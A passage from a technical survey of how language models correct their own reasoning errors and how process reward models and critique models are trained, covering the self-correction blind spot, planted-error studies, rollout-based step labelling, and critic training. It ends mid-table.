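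Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. The blind spot is 0 if accuracy is the same wherever the error appears, and 1 if the model corrects only errors in the user's message. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. That gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.97.

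The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions with errors made by a language model. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without training in long reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had little or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training. On the GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% that the models reached when the errors were in the user's message. Adding "But" or "However" instead raised accuracy to about 60%. For most of these planted errors, the models were able to find the right answer but didn't recheck their work without a cue.

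### Recovery from planted errors

Silver and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025, reporting that models often recover from errors planted in their reasoning. The overtime-pay example comes from this study. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, then Llama 3.1 405B altered a detail before the model continued. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Normal solution | After a planted error |
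|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |

These results agree with Tsui's more than the two studies' conclusions suggest, since large models in both studies recovered from some errors but not all. When the error was in the model's own turn, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer on 28% of Tsui's GSM8K problems and Qwen 2.5 72B on 58%.

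They differ mainly in what they compare the recovery rate with. Silver and colleagues ask whether models can correct themselves at all, so a rate of around 40% is evidence that they can. Tsui compares a model's response to its own errors with its response to a user's. Llama 3.3 70B corrected about 88% of the GSM8K errors when they came from the user, so 28% looks like a serious failure. A model can be able to correct itself and still miss many errors that it would correct if they came from a user.

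Where the error appears also matters. Silver and colleagues interrupt the model partway through a solution, so it has to keep working and may notice a conflict with the original problem. In Tsui's trivial questions, the wrong answer is already complete, so the model can stop there.

Later studies also found that recovery improves with model size and with training in reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) planted errors in reasoning chains given to 13 models. Small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy when the errors were mathematical, and larger models lost much less.

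von Recum and colleagues altered the chains of nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters and unrelated text, then sampled eight continuations from each altered chain. On nearly all problems, most continuations still reached the right answer, although small models and early alterations gave worse results. The test used only problems that every model had solved before, so it shows recovery where the models already had the necessary skill.

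Recovery took extra reasoning, and some alterations more than tripled the length of the chain. One of the harmless changes, a paraphrase by another model that kept the chain's meaning, also lowered accuracy. After the paraphrase, the reasoning model wrote fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". This suggests that how often the model expresses doubt depends partly on the style of the preceding text.

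*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports a less favourable result. Reasoning models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked about them but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. Short, irrelevant thoughts sometimes distracted larger models more than smaller ones. von Recum and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment of this kind for opening the chain with misleading text unrelated to the model's own reasoning. Their finding that early alterations do more damage is consistent with this criticism, because a model altered early has less sound reasoning to return to.

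### Missing knowledge

The simplest explanation for a failed correction is that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the error. Tsui's comparison rules this out when the model corrects the same planted error in a user's message, but it is much weaker evidence against this explanation for errors that models make naturally.

Tsui collected wrong solutions and answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had not corrected in their own turn, then showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, so the blind spot accounts for at least 4 to 11% of these errors. For the rest, the models may have lacked the knowledge to correct them, or they may have failed to use it both in their own turn and in the user's.

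Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65% of the planted GSM8K errors in a user's message, but only 10% of its own natural errors from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions. The harder problems in ProcessBench explain only a little of this gap, since excluding its two most difficult sources raises the correction rate to just 12%. Planted errors are often in solutions that the model could have completed correctly, while natural errors tend to occur where it lacks the necessary knowledge or skill, which showing it the error again doesn't supply.

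The 64.5% average is therefore not the share of real mistakes a model could fix by looking again. For small models, that share may be closer to a tenth. Tsui did not run this test on larger models or reasoning models.

### Training without corrections

Models learn to answer from example conversations, and those examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in eight training sets. The typical example contained none in five ordinary sets and 170 in OpenThoughts3, which consists of text from a reasoning model.

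To test whether such data makes a difference, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy when the error was in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking rather than new mathematical knowledge.

Two details make the result less impressive. Accuracy with errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, and under the formula that drop also makes the blind spot smaller. Text from a reasoning model also differs from ordinary training examples in many ways, including how thoroughly it works through a problem. The experiment shows that such text helps, but the corrections in it may not be the only reason.

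### The role attached to the text

Chat models receive each message labeled with a role, such as user or assistant. The blind spot may arise because a model continues text under its own label but answers text under the user's label.

Tsui looked for this distinction inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of each error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference. Subtracting this average difference while a model processed an error in its own turn, a technique called steering, made its activations more like those for an error in the user's turn.

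At the strongest setting, steering raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random change of the same size gave 2.8%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8%. A difference calculated from the GSM8K problems also worked on the other sets in most cases, so it isn't specific to one kind of question. Both models still did better when the errors were in a user's message. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so the word must work mostly through a different mechanism.

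Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, changed the role in which a claim appeared without editing the model's activations. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own thoughts and asked it to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool's output or a note from memory. In most of the 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective of these roles made the model far more likely to reject the claim explicitly. For Llama 3.3 70B on logic puzzles, the rejection rate rose from zero to 93% when the copy was a user message.

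Chen and colleagues tested whether the copy works simply because it draws the model's attention to the claim. Repeating the claim inside the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only 7 points, and warning Qwen 2.5 72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help. Each of the main comparisons used just 30 problems, all chosen because the model had previously failed to correct the error, so the size of the effect in everyday use is unknown.

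Requiring a model to explicitly reject the false claim is also a stricter test than requiring a correct final answer. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the claim, and moving it to another role made no significant difference to final accuracy. Studies of planted errors can therefore also disagree if one grades only the final answer and another requires the model to name the mistake.

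A model may also fail to mention an error because it has accepted it. In a separate test on problems it normally solved, Qwen 2.5 72B adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from a user, a tool or memory.

### Commitment to earlier text

A model that has made a false statement may then defend it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no and offered 13 × 745 as a factorisation, although that product is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no.

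ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before working out the answer. When that first word was wrong, they invented facts to support it. In a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Every claim in this check was false, so a tendency to say no would raise both figures.

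Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which teaches models to write text consistent with what comes before it. Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors, because they no longer had to commit to an answer with the first word. But when the reasoning went wrong, the later steps usually contained false claims that the models could recognise as false when asked about them separately. Zhang and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning models on examples that retract a wrong answer and then give the right one.

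Errors can also make unrelated errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen proportion of mistakes. They graded each new addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

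The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They lost some accuracy even with a perfect record, because long contexts are difficult. Earlier mistakes affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but did not affect models that reasoned before each answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained to predict likely text, a history full of errors makes further errors more likely.

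*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It traces how an error spreads through attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens.

Earlier text influences a model but doesn't determine what it writes next. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the false claim stayed in the model's thoughts even when a copy appeared elsewhere, and the model could still reject it. Adding "Wait" also leaves the error in place. So the presence of a false statement can't by itself explain why a model fails to correct it.

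Commitment, role and training data may be parts of one explanation. If a model's training examples almost never contain retractions, it learns to build on whatever appears in its own turn and to question only what others write. Reasoning models, whose training includes corrections, show much less of all three effects. For example, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim in every trial by Chen and colleagues, including those where the claim appeared only in its own thoughts.

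## Labelling reasoning steps by search

People can label the steps of a solution by hand, but most researchers now derive the labels from final answers, which a program can check.

### Labels by hand

Lightman and colleagues published the human labels used to train their process reward model as PRM800K, which covers about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Before the main phase, each labeller marked 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the work and removed labellers whose labelling quality fell too far.

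To get more out of each label, they mostly showed labellers solutions that their current critic rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The critic must have missed at least one mistake in each one. In a smaller simulation, with a large critic in place of the human labellers, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) infer from the 75% threshold that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. That is a worst case, since 75% was the minimum for admission. Still, competition mathematics is clearly harder to mark than the simple puzzles of BIG-Bench Mistake, where untrained people agreed almost perfectly.

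### Rollouts from every prefix

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step of a solution using a language model, called the completer, in place of the labellers.

1. Cut the solution just after the step.
2. Have the completer write N rollouts from that prefix.
3. Compare each final answer with the known right answer.
4. Turn the number of successes into a label.

A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. They trained their critic on hard labels, mainly because a language model can learn them as two special tokens without changing its design.

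To check the labels, the researchers labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With Llama 2 70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched 86% of the human ones. Older automatic methods, which compare each step with reference solutions, matched at most 76%. At 86% accuracy per step, all the labels in a six-step solution would be right only about 40% of the time if the errors were independent.

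The method is also expensive. A ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, each of which may run to many steps.

### Binary search for the first error

A critic needs labels only up to the first error, so not every prefix has to be checked. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, which takes a solution with a wrong final answer and finds the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. Suppose the solution has 16 pieces and the error is in the seventh.

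1. Cut after piece 8. None of the eight rollouts succeed, so the error must be in pieces 1 to 8.
2. Cut after piece 4. Two succeed, so the error is in pieces 5 to 8.
3. Cut after piece 6. Four succeed, so the error is in piece 7 or 8.
4. Cut after piece 7. None succeed, so the error is in piece 7.

The search takes 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts, while checking every piece would take 16 × 8 = 128. In general, for M pieces and k rollouts per check, the search takes about k log₂ M rollouts instead of kM.

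The pieces of text are roughly equal in length, so a cut can fall in the middle of a sentence. Luo and colleagues argue that a critic doesn't need steps with clean boundaries.

A misleading check does more damage here than when every prefix is checked. If one rollout had recovered from the error after piece 8, the search would have moved to pieces 9 to 16 and never returned to piece 7. The method assumes this doesn't happen. To make it rarer, Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

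### Monte Carlo tree search

A single binary search discards its rollouts after counting them. OmegaPRM keeps them for later searches, using a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in the Go program AlphaGo. Each node in the tree is a prefix, and each branch is a possible next step. Standard Monte Carlo tree search repeats four stages.

1. Selection: starting from the bare problem, follow the highest-scoring branch at each node until reaching one that the search has not yet explored.
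2. Expansion: add one or more possible next steps below that node.
3. Simulation: estimate the value of the new prefix, for example by writing a rollout from it.
4. Backpropagation: update the visit counts and average values of all the nodes on the path back to the problem.

The selection score has two parts, the estimated value and a bonus for branches that the search has rarely visited. Without the bonus, the search would keep returning to whichever branch did well first. OmegaPRM calculates the bonus as follows:

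bonus = c × √(visits to all prefixes) ÷ (1 + visits to this prefix)

Luo and colleagues set c to 0.125. They also changed the selection stage. Go allows at most 361 moves per turn, but a language model can write an unlimited number of next steps, and it can write a complete solution almost as easily as a single step. OmegaPRM therefore picks a complete rollout from a pool instead of following branches down the tree. It favours wrong answers that began from promising prefixes, much as Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing wrong solutions. If v is the value of the prefix and the length is in tokens, the first part of the score is:

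rollout value = 0.5^(1 − v) × 0.9^(length ÷ 500)

For example, two wrong rollouts of 250 tokens, one from a prefix with value 7/8 and one from a prefix with value 1/8, have rollout values of 0.87 and 0.52. If the search has made 16 visits in total, with three to the first prefix and none to the second, the bonuses are 0.125 and 0.5. The scores are then 0.99 and 1.02, so the search tries the second prefix next.

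OmegaPRM runs a binary search on the selected rollout, then adds the prefixes it checked, up to the error, to the tree and the new rollouts to the pool. It repeats this up to 100 times per problem. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step. Binary search saves only a factor of four in the 16-piece example, so reusing rollouts probably explains much of this 75-fold gain. Labels from one tree share many of their prefixes, so the gain in information is less than 75-fold.

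Both systems need the right answer to every problem, so neither can label open-ended work.

### Value and correctness

The miscopied inequality from the beginning shows where such labels go wrong. Step 2 has 16 where it should have 20, and step 3 follows from step 2. Suppose a completer writes eight rollouts from each prefix and gets the invented results below. The change for step 1 assumes that six of eight rollouts succeed from the problem alone.

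| Prefix ends after | Successful rollouts | Value | Change in value | Hard label | Actual status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.125 | 1 | Correct |
| Step 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.75 | 1 | First error |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | Follows from step 2 |

One rollout after step 2 succeeded, perhaps because the completer reread the problem and restored the 20. Under the hard rule, that one success is enough to label step 2 correct, so the first error is placed at step 3. A critic trained on these labels would learn to accept the miscopied bound and reject a valid deduction from it. If a program then cut the chain before step 3, the 16 would stay in the prefix.

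The value may be accurate, since this completer may really succeed about one time in eight after step 2. The mistake is treating any value above zero as proof that the steps are correct. A step's value can change with the model that continues the chain, even though its correctness stays the same.

Luo and colleagues justify the hard rule by arguing that, false positives aside, a prefix in logical reasoning should count as correct if any rollout from it is correct. This would work if completers always built on the steps they were given. Reasoning models often retract steps, so the rule is likely to fail more often when they are the completers.

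The opposite fault, labelling a sound step 0, occurs when the completer is too weak to finish the problem. More rollouts make this less likely, but they also make it more likely that at least one will reach the right answer after a wrong step, either by luck or by correcting the error. The table shows how often each fault occurs if rollouts succeed 10% of the time after the wrong step and 5% of the time after the sound one.

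| Rollouts | Wrong step labelled 1 | Sound step labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

Changing the number of rollouts cannot remove both faults. Wang and colleagues saw part of this trade-off in their data, where hard labels became less accurate beyond four rollouts because of false positives. Soft labels moved closer to human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

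### Hard or soft labels

Soft labels preserve the difference between seven successes and one. In the example, a cut-off at 0.5 would correctly place the first error at step 2. On a small test set, Luo and colleagues found that a critic trained on soft labels judged 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference, but they measured how well critics chose between whole solutions, which tests the step scores less directly.

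A soft label doesn't correct for a weak completer, because a sound step still gets a low value if the completer rarely reaches the right answer from it. The label is also a rough estimate. If the true value of a prefix is 0.5, the share of successes among eight rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so shares near 0.3 or 0.7 are common.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a critic on the count of successes, such as 7 out of 8, rather than the ratio 0.875. Their critic predicts a range of plausible values for the chance of success, described by a mean and a concentration. High concentration means that the critic is confident in its estimate, and training penalises it heavily if the observed count is far from what the mean predicts. This helps a user decide how far to trust a score. But the confidence concerns only the chance of success,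 so the critic could be very sure that this chance is about 0.1 after a step without having learned whether the step is true.

### Choosing the completer

Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to the human ones. They also found that completers did much better when trained on the questions they were labelling, and they recommend such training. The risk is that a completer that remembers an answer could reach it even from a false prefix.

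*Athena* (2025) uses both a weak and a strong completer to label reasoning steps in problems with images. It keeps a label only if the two agree, which leaves a smaller but cleaner training set.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) traces much of the noise in rollout labels to their dependence on the completer. To reduce this noise, it describes asking another language model to judge the steps and keeping a solution only if the judge and the rollouts put the error in the same place. About 40% of 860,000 examples passed this filter. The critic trained on them located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, but only about as well as one trained on a larger set labelled by the judge alone.

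*SCAN* (2025) treats the labels as noisy data and tries to reduce both the noise and the cost of sampling.

### Progress instead of value

In the running example, the value falls furthest at step 2, so the change in value locates the error better than the hard label does. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose scoring steps by this change, which they call progress:

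progress of step k = value after step k − value before step k

Setlur and colleagues' main argument concerns beam search, in which a program extends several prefixes at once and keeps only the most promising. Suppose one prefix's next step lowers its value from 0.60 to 0.55, while another's raises its value from 0.30 to 0.50. A program that keeps the prefix with the highest value would choose the first, even though its latest step did harm, because the value mixes the quality of the latest step with the quality of everything before it. Setlur and colleagues therefore add progress to the value, with a weight that controls how much progress counts.

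They measure progress with a separate model, the prover, because the solver's own progress adds nothing to reinforcement learning, where the standard algorithm already derives the same quantity from final answers. But a prover shows no progress at any step if it succeeds from almost anywhere or almost always fails.

One way to build a prover of moderate strength is to let the solver make K attempts and keep the best. If the solver succeeds with probability p and a correct attempt is always chosen when there is one, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose p is 0.3 after a good step and 0.1 after a bad one, a gap of 0.2. With four attempts, the probabilities become 0.76 and 0.34, and the gap grows to 0.42. With 32 attempts, they become almost 1 and about 0.97, and the gap shrinks to about 0.03. Setlur and colleagues found in their experiments that moderate values of K worked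 best, and that a prover could help even a solver stronger than itself.

Progress still doesn't measure correctness. An error that the solver nearly always repairs reduces progress by almost nothing, and a true statement that leads the solver towards a dead end scores below zero. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they want to guide a solver towards right answers and think it may need trivial or even incorrect steps on the way. A large drop in value is therefore useful evidence that a step is false, but not proof.

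### Training a critic and a solver together

*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) uses tree search in repeated rounds to produce training data for both the critic and the model that solves the problems.

1. The current critic guides a tree search over the solver's steps. Because it can score partial solutions, the search doesn't have to finish every branch.
2. A program removes unfinished branches and compares the remaining answers with the answer key.
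3. The solver trains on the solutions with right answers, and the critic trains on new step values calculated from the tree.

The improved solver and critic then begin the next round. The step values depend on how many steps remain as well as on whether a step can lead to the right answer:

new value = old value ± (1 − old value) ÷ (m + 1)

Here m is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer in the tree. The sign is plus if the step lies on a path to the right answer and minus otherwise. A value below zero becomes zero. For a wrong step, m keeps its value from the previous prefix.

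A correct four-step solution to the inequality would get the values 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. If the solver miscopies the bound at step 2 and no branch from there reaches the correct answer, the value drops from 0.25 to about 0.06. The values rise steadily over a correct solution, whereas the share of successful rollouts could stay near 1 throughout an easy problem.

The sign comes from the same kind of test as a hard label. A single branch that recovers from the miscopied bound changes the sign from minus to plus, which trains the critic to rate the step as good. The solver's training data has a similar weakness, because a solution can reach the right answer through a false step. Zhang and colleagues aimed to reduce this problem. A good critic can steer the search away from such solutions, but those that remain will pass a check of only the final answer.

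### Steps that software can check

For some problems, a program can judge each step directly. Pisano and Navigli used planning problems, such as rearranging a stack of blocks or moving cargo between cities. Each problem has a starting state, a set of actions with exact rules, and a goal. A classical planning program can find the best sequence of actions without a language model.

At each state on the way to the goal, their system samples several actions at random, including illegal ones, and uses the planner to help grade them. It then takes the best action to reach the next state. Templates turn the actions into ordinary English. The grades are as follows.

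| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the best plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not part of any best plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a best plan | 1 |

This produced nearly a million labelled steps from about 15,000 problems. Pisano and Navigli criticise Math-Shepherd for measuring how useful a step is rather than whether it is correct. Their own scale also largely measures usefulness, since only the lowest grade marks an illegal action and the other four rank legal ones. But the planner calculates usefulness exactly, so the grades don't depend on a language model's skill.

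The templates produce stilted text, so Pisano and Navigli mix it with PRM800K or Math-Shepherd data. Critics trained on the mixture improved on mathematics and other subjects, which suggests that some of what they learn from planning carries over to those subjects.

Other researchers label steps with software that checks logic and mathematical proofs. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes a system that rewrites each step of a logic solution as a separate inference and tests its validity with the program Z3. *LeanPRM* (2026) extends the approach to proofs written in ordinary language, using labels based on the proof checker Lean. The trained critic reads only the ordinary text. These labels record whether a step is correct rather than how likely a model is to succeed. For ordinary text, however, they can be only as reliable as the translation into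 formal language.

### Learning from outcomes without rollouts

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic without step labels, using only whether each solution's final answer was right. It assumes that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. The critic predicts the probability that each prefix of a solution already contains an error. A formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, which training compares with whether the final answer was right.

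The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest p. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the critic learned to judge only the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to every earlier prefix. They use a weighted average instead, in which prefixes with a higher p count for more:

prediction = sum of w × p, with each weight w proportional to e^(p/α)

With α = 1, a critic that scores the four prefixes of the inequality 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 predicts an error with probability 0.79. A critic that scores them 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 predicts an error with probability 0.42. Since the solution is wrong, training favours the first critic, whose score rises at step 2. It would favour even more a critic that also gave step 1 a high score, but sound steps like step 1 also appear in successful solutions, where training penalises high scores.

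Jia and colleagues prove that the true labels give the lowest average loss if α is small enough and sound prefixes aren't too overrepresented in failed solutions. Their main experiments use α = 1, which limits any prefix to about 2.7 times the weight of another, so it is unclear whether the proof covers them. They also chose that setting using human error labels from part of a test benchmark, so the method did depend on a few step labels. Solutions that reach the right answer through false steps violate the method's basic assumption. They report that their critics still perform worse than those trained on human labels.

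Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, ask how a step changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer and to several wrong ones. The probabilities come directly from the model, without any rollouts:

reward = change in log probability of the right answer − average change for the wrong answers

Suppose the miscopied bound lowers the probability of the right answer, 2, from 0.5 to 0.2, and raises that of the wrong answer, 1, from 0.2 to 0.6. If we count only this wrong answer, the reward is ln(0.2/0.5) − ln(0.6/0.2), or about −2.0. A correct step 2 that raised the probability of the right answer to 0.7 and lowered that of the wrong one to 0.1 would get about +1.0.

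This took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than eight rollouts per prefix. The rewards for early steps were noisy because the model was still far from an answer, so Lee and colleagues also tried a hybrid that uses rollouts for the first step. The hybrid still took 70% less time. Like progress, this reward measures how a step moves a model towards the known answer, so a false step that doesn't mislead the model can still score well.

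### Learning without answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also do without final answers. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and take the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. They score a step as the possible first error by multiplying the probability of a minus after that step by the probabilities of a plus after every earlier step.

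For the inequality, suppose the probabilities of a plus after the four steps are 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The score for a first error at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Step 1 gets 0.10, step 3 gets 0.18, and step 4 and "no error" get 0.09 each, so step 2 is the most plausible choice.

Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions in one long text, so that the marked solutions serve as examples for later ones. If every solution has the same mark, such as an error at step 2, the model can continue the pattern and give a high score regardless of where the errors are. Gadetsky and colleagues add a correction to the score to counter this, then use reinforcement learning to train a critic to choose error positions with high joint scores. After training, the critic judges each solution separately.

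These labels don't depend on whether a solution succeeds, so a lucky recovery after step 2 can't make that step look correct. But if the model that supplies the probabilities consistently accepts a certain kind of false step, the training rewards the critic for accepting it too.

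## Training critics that explain errors

A low score at step 2 of the inequality shows a solver where to restart, but not that the bound should be 20. A written critique can provide both. To train a critic to write one, developers need example critiques or a reward for good ones, and a way to distinguish sound critiques from merely plausible ones.

### Bugs inserted by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to review code. Contractors produced most of its training data in four steps.

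1. Edit code that ChatGPT wrote, adding a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
3. Check that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three tries.
4. Rank several critiques of the edited code, including one made from their own description.

In one case, the original code created n separate lists. The contractor changed it to create n references to the same list, so that editing one would change them all.

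A reward model learned to predict the contractors' rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to score well on it. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could judge each critique against it. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better when they had no known bug to refer to.

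To test CriticGPT, OpenAI compared its critiques with those of contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Judges who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the error itself, and in more than 80% when a contractor had inserted it. The 63% figure is a better guide to real use. The contractors were typical of the people OpenAI paid for such work, but they wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

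Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. To control this trade-off, a program sampled 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest selection score:

selection score = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. Without this search, CriticGPT was more cautious, and on ChatGPT's own errors it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. With the search, it still invented bugs and made trivial complaints far more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited its critiques produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between thoroughness and invented bugs would be best for training other models,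 because testing it would have been too expensive.

The critic was also run on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since the 24% appears to cover only answers that the critic flagged.

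### Keeping critiques that lead to a right answer

A cheaper method is to have a model write the critiques and keep those that work. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) had a model judge a solution step by step and rewrite it from the first step it called wrong. A program then compared the answers with the answer key and applied five rules to decide which critiques to keep.

| Original answer | Critique | Revised answer | Decision |
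|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Finds no error | None | Try another critique |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Wrong | Try another critique |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Right | Keep |
| Right | Finds no error | None | Keep |
| Right | Finds an error | None | Try another critique |

For the inequality, these rules keep a critique that places the error in step 2 and leads the solver to the answer 2. They would also keep a critique that places the error in step 3, provided the solver went back to the problem and restored the 20. If a solution reaches the right answer through a false step, the rules reject a critique that identifies that step and keep one that misses it.

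GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first critiques and revisions, and Llama 3 70B learned from them. The trained model then criticised its own solutions to produce more data. Revision with this critic raised accuracy on GSM8K from 91.7% to 93.3%, but on 500 MATH problems accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 57.8%, a gain of one problem. The training itself helped more, raising MATH accuracy from 50.4% to 57.6% before any revision. Zheng and colleagues conclude that learning to criticise also improves problem-solving, but the training data included corrected solutions by GPT-4 Turbo, which could explain much of the gain.

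Xi and colleagues used a stricter filter in AutoMathCritique, the source of the inequality example. They collected flawed solutions in three ways: sampling many attempts, resampling the later steps of a correct solution at a higher temperature, and asking a model to insert a specific type of error. GPT-4o then wrote the critiques using hints. It received a correct solution for comparison when critiquing sampled attempts, and also the exact location and nature of the mistake when critiquing inserted errors.

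The solver revised each flawed solution ten times, and a critique stayed in the dataset only if more than three revisions were right. Requiring just one success would have let in more bad critiques, because the solver sometimes ignored the critique and fixed the error itself. But the filter works less well on easier problems. If the solver ignores a useless critique and still reaches the right answer 60% of the time, the critique passes about 95% of the time. If the solver succeeds only 5% of the time, the critique passes about 0.1% of the time. Ten more revisions without a critique would show how much the critique had helped.

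The final dataset had 76,321 examples. The table shows the percentage of problems that a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B solved with different critics.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Trained critic, 8 billion parameters | 63.3 | 24.3 |
| Trained critic, 70 billion parameters | 76.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 40.0 |

Xi and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how many of 100 attempts the solver got right. The critic helped very little on easy problems and much more on hard ones, which makes sense because easy problems leave few wrong answers to correct. The large critics could also solve many of these problems themselves, so some of their help may have come from knowledge the solver lacked. All of these results come from 2024 models.

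### Comparing two branches of a search tree

Tree search produces both failed and successful solutions to the same problem, often with the same opening steps. In *MMC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use pairs of these failed and successful solutions to train a critic for questions about images. Their procedure also works for text.

1. Run a tree search and pick a path that reaches the right answer.
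2. For each path with a wrong answer, find the last point it shares with the successful one.
3. Show a model the two branches after that point and have it explain the mistake in the failed one.
4. Have the solver revise the failed solution ten times with this critique, and keep the critique if at least three revisions are right.

Suppose a search on the inequality produces these two branches after step 1.

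| Step | Successful branch | Failed branch |
|---|---|---|
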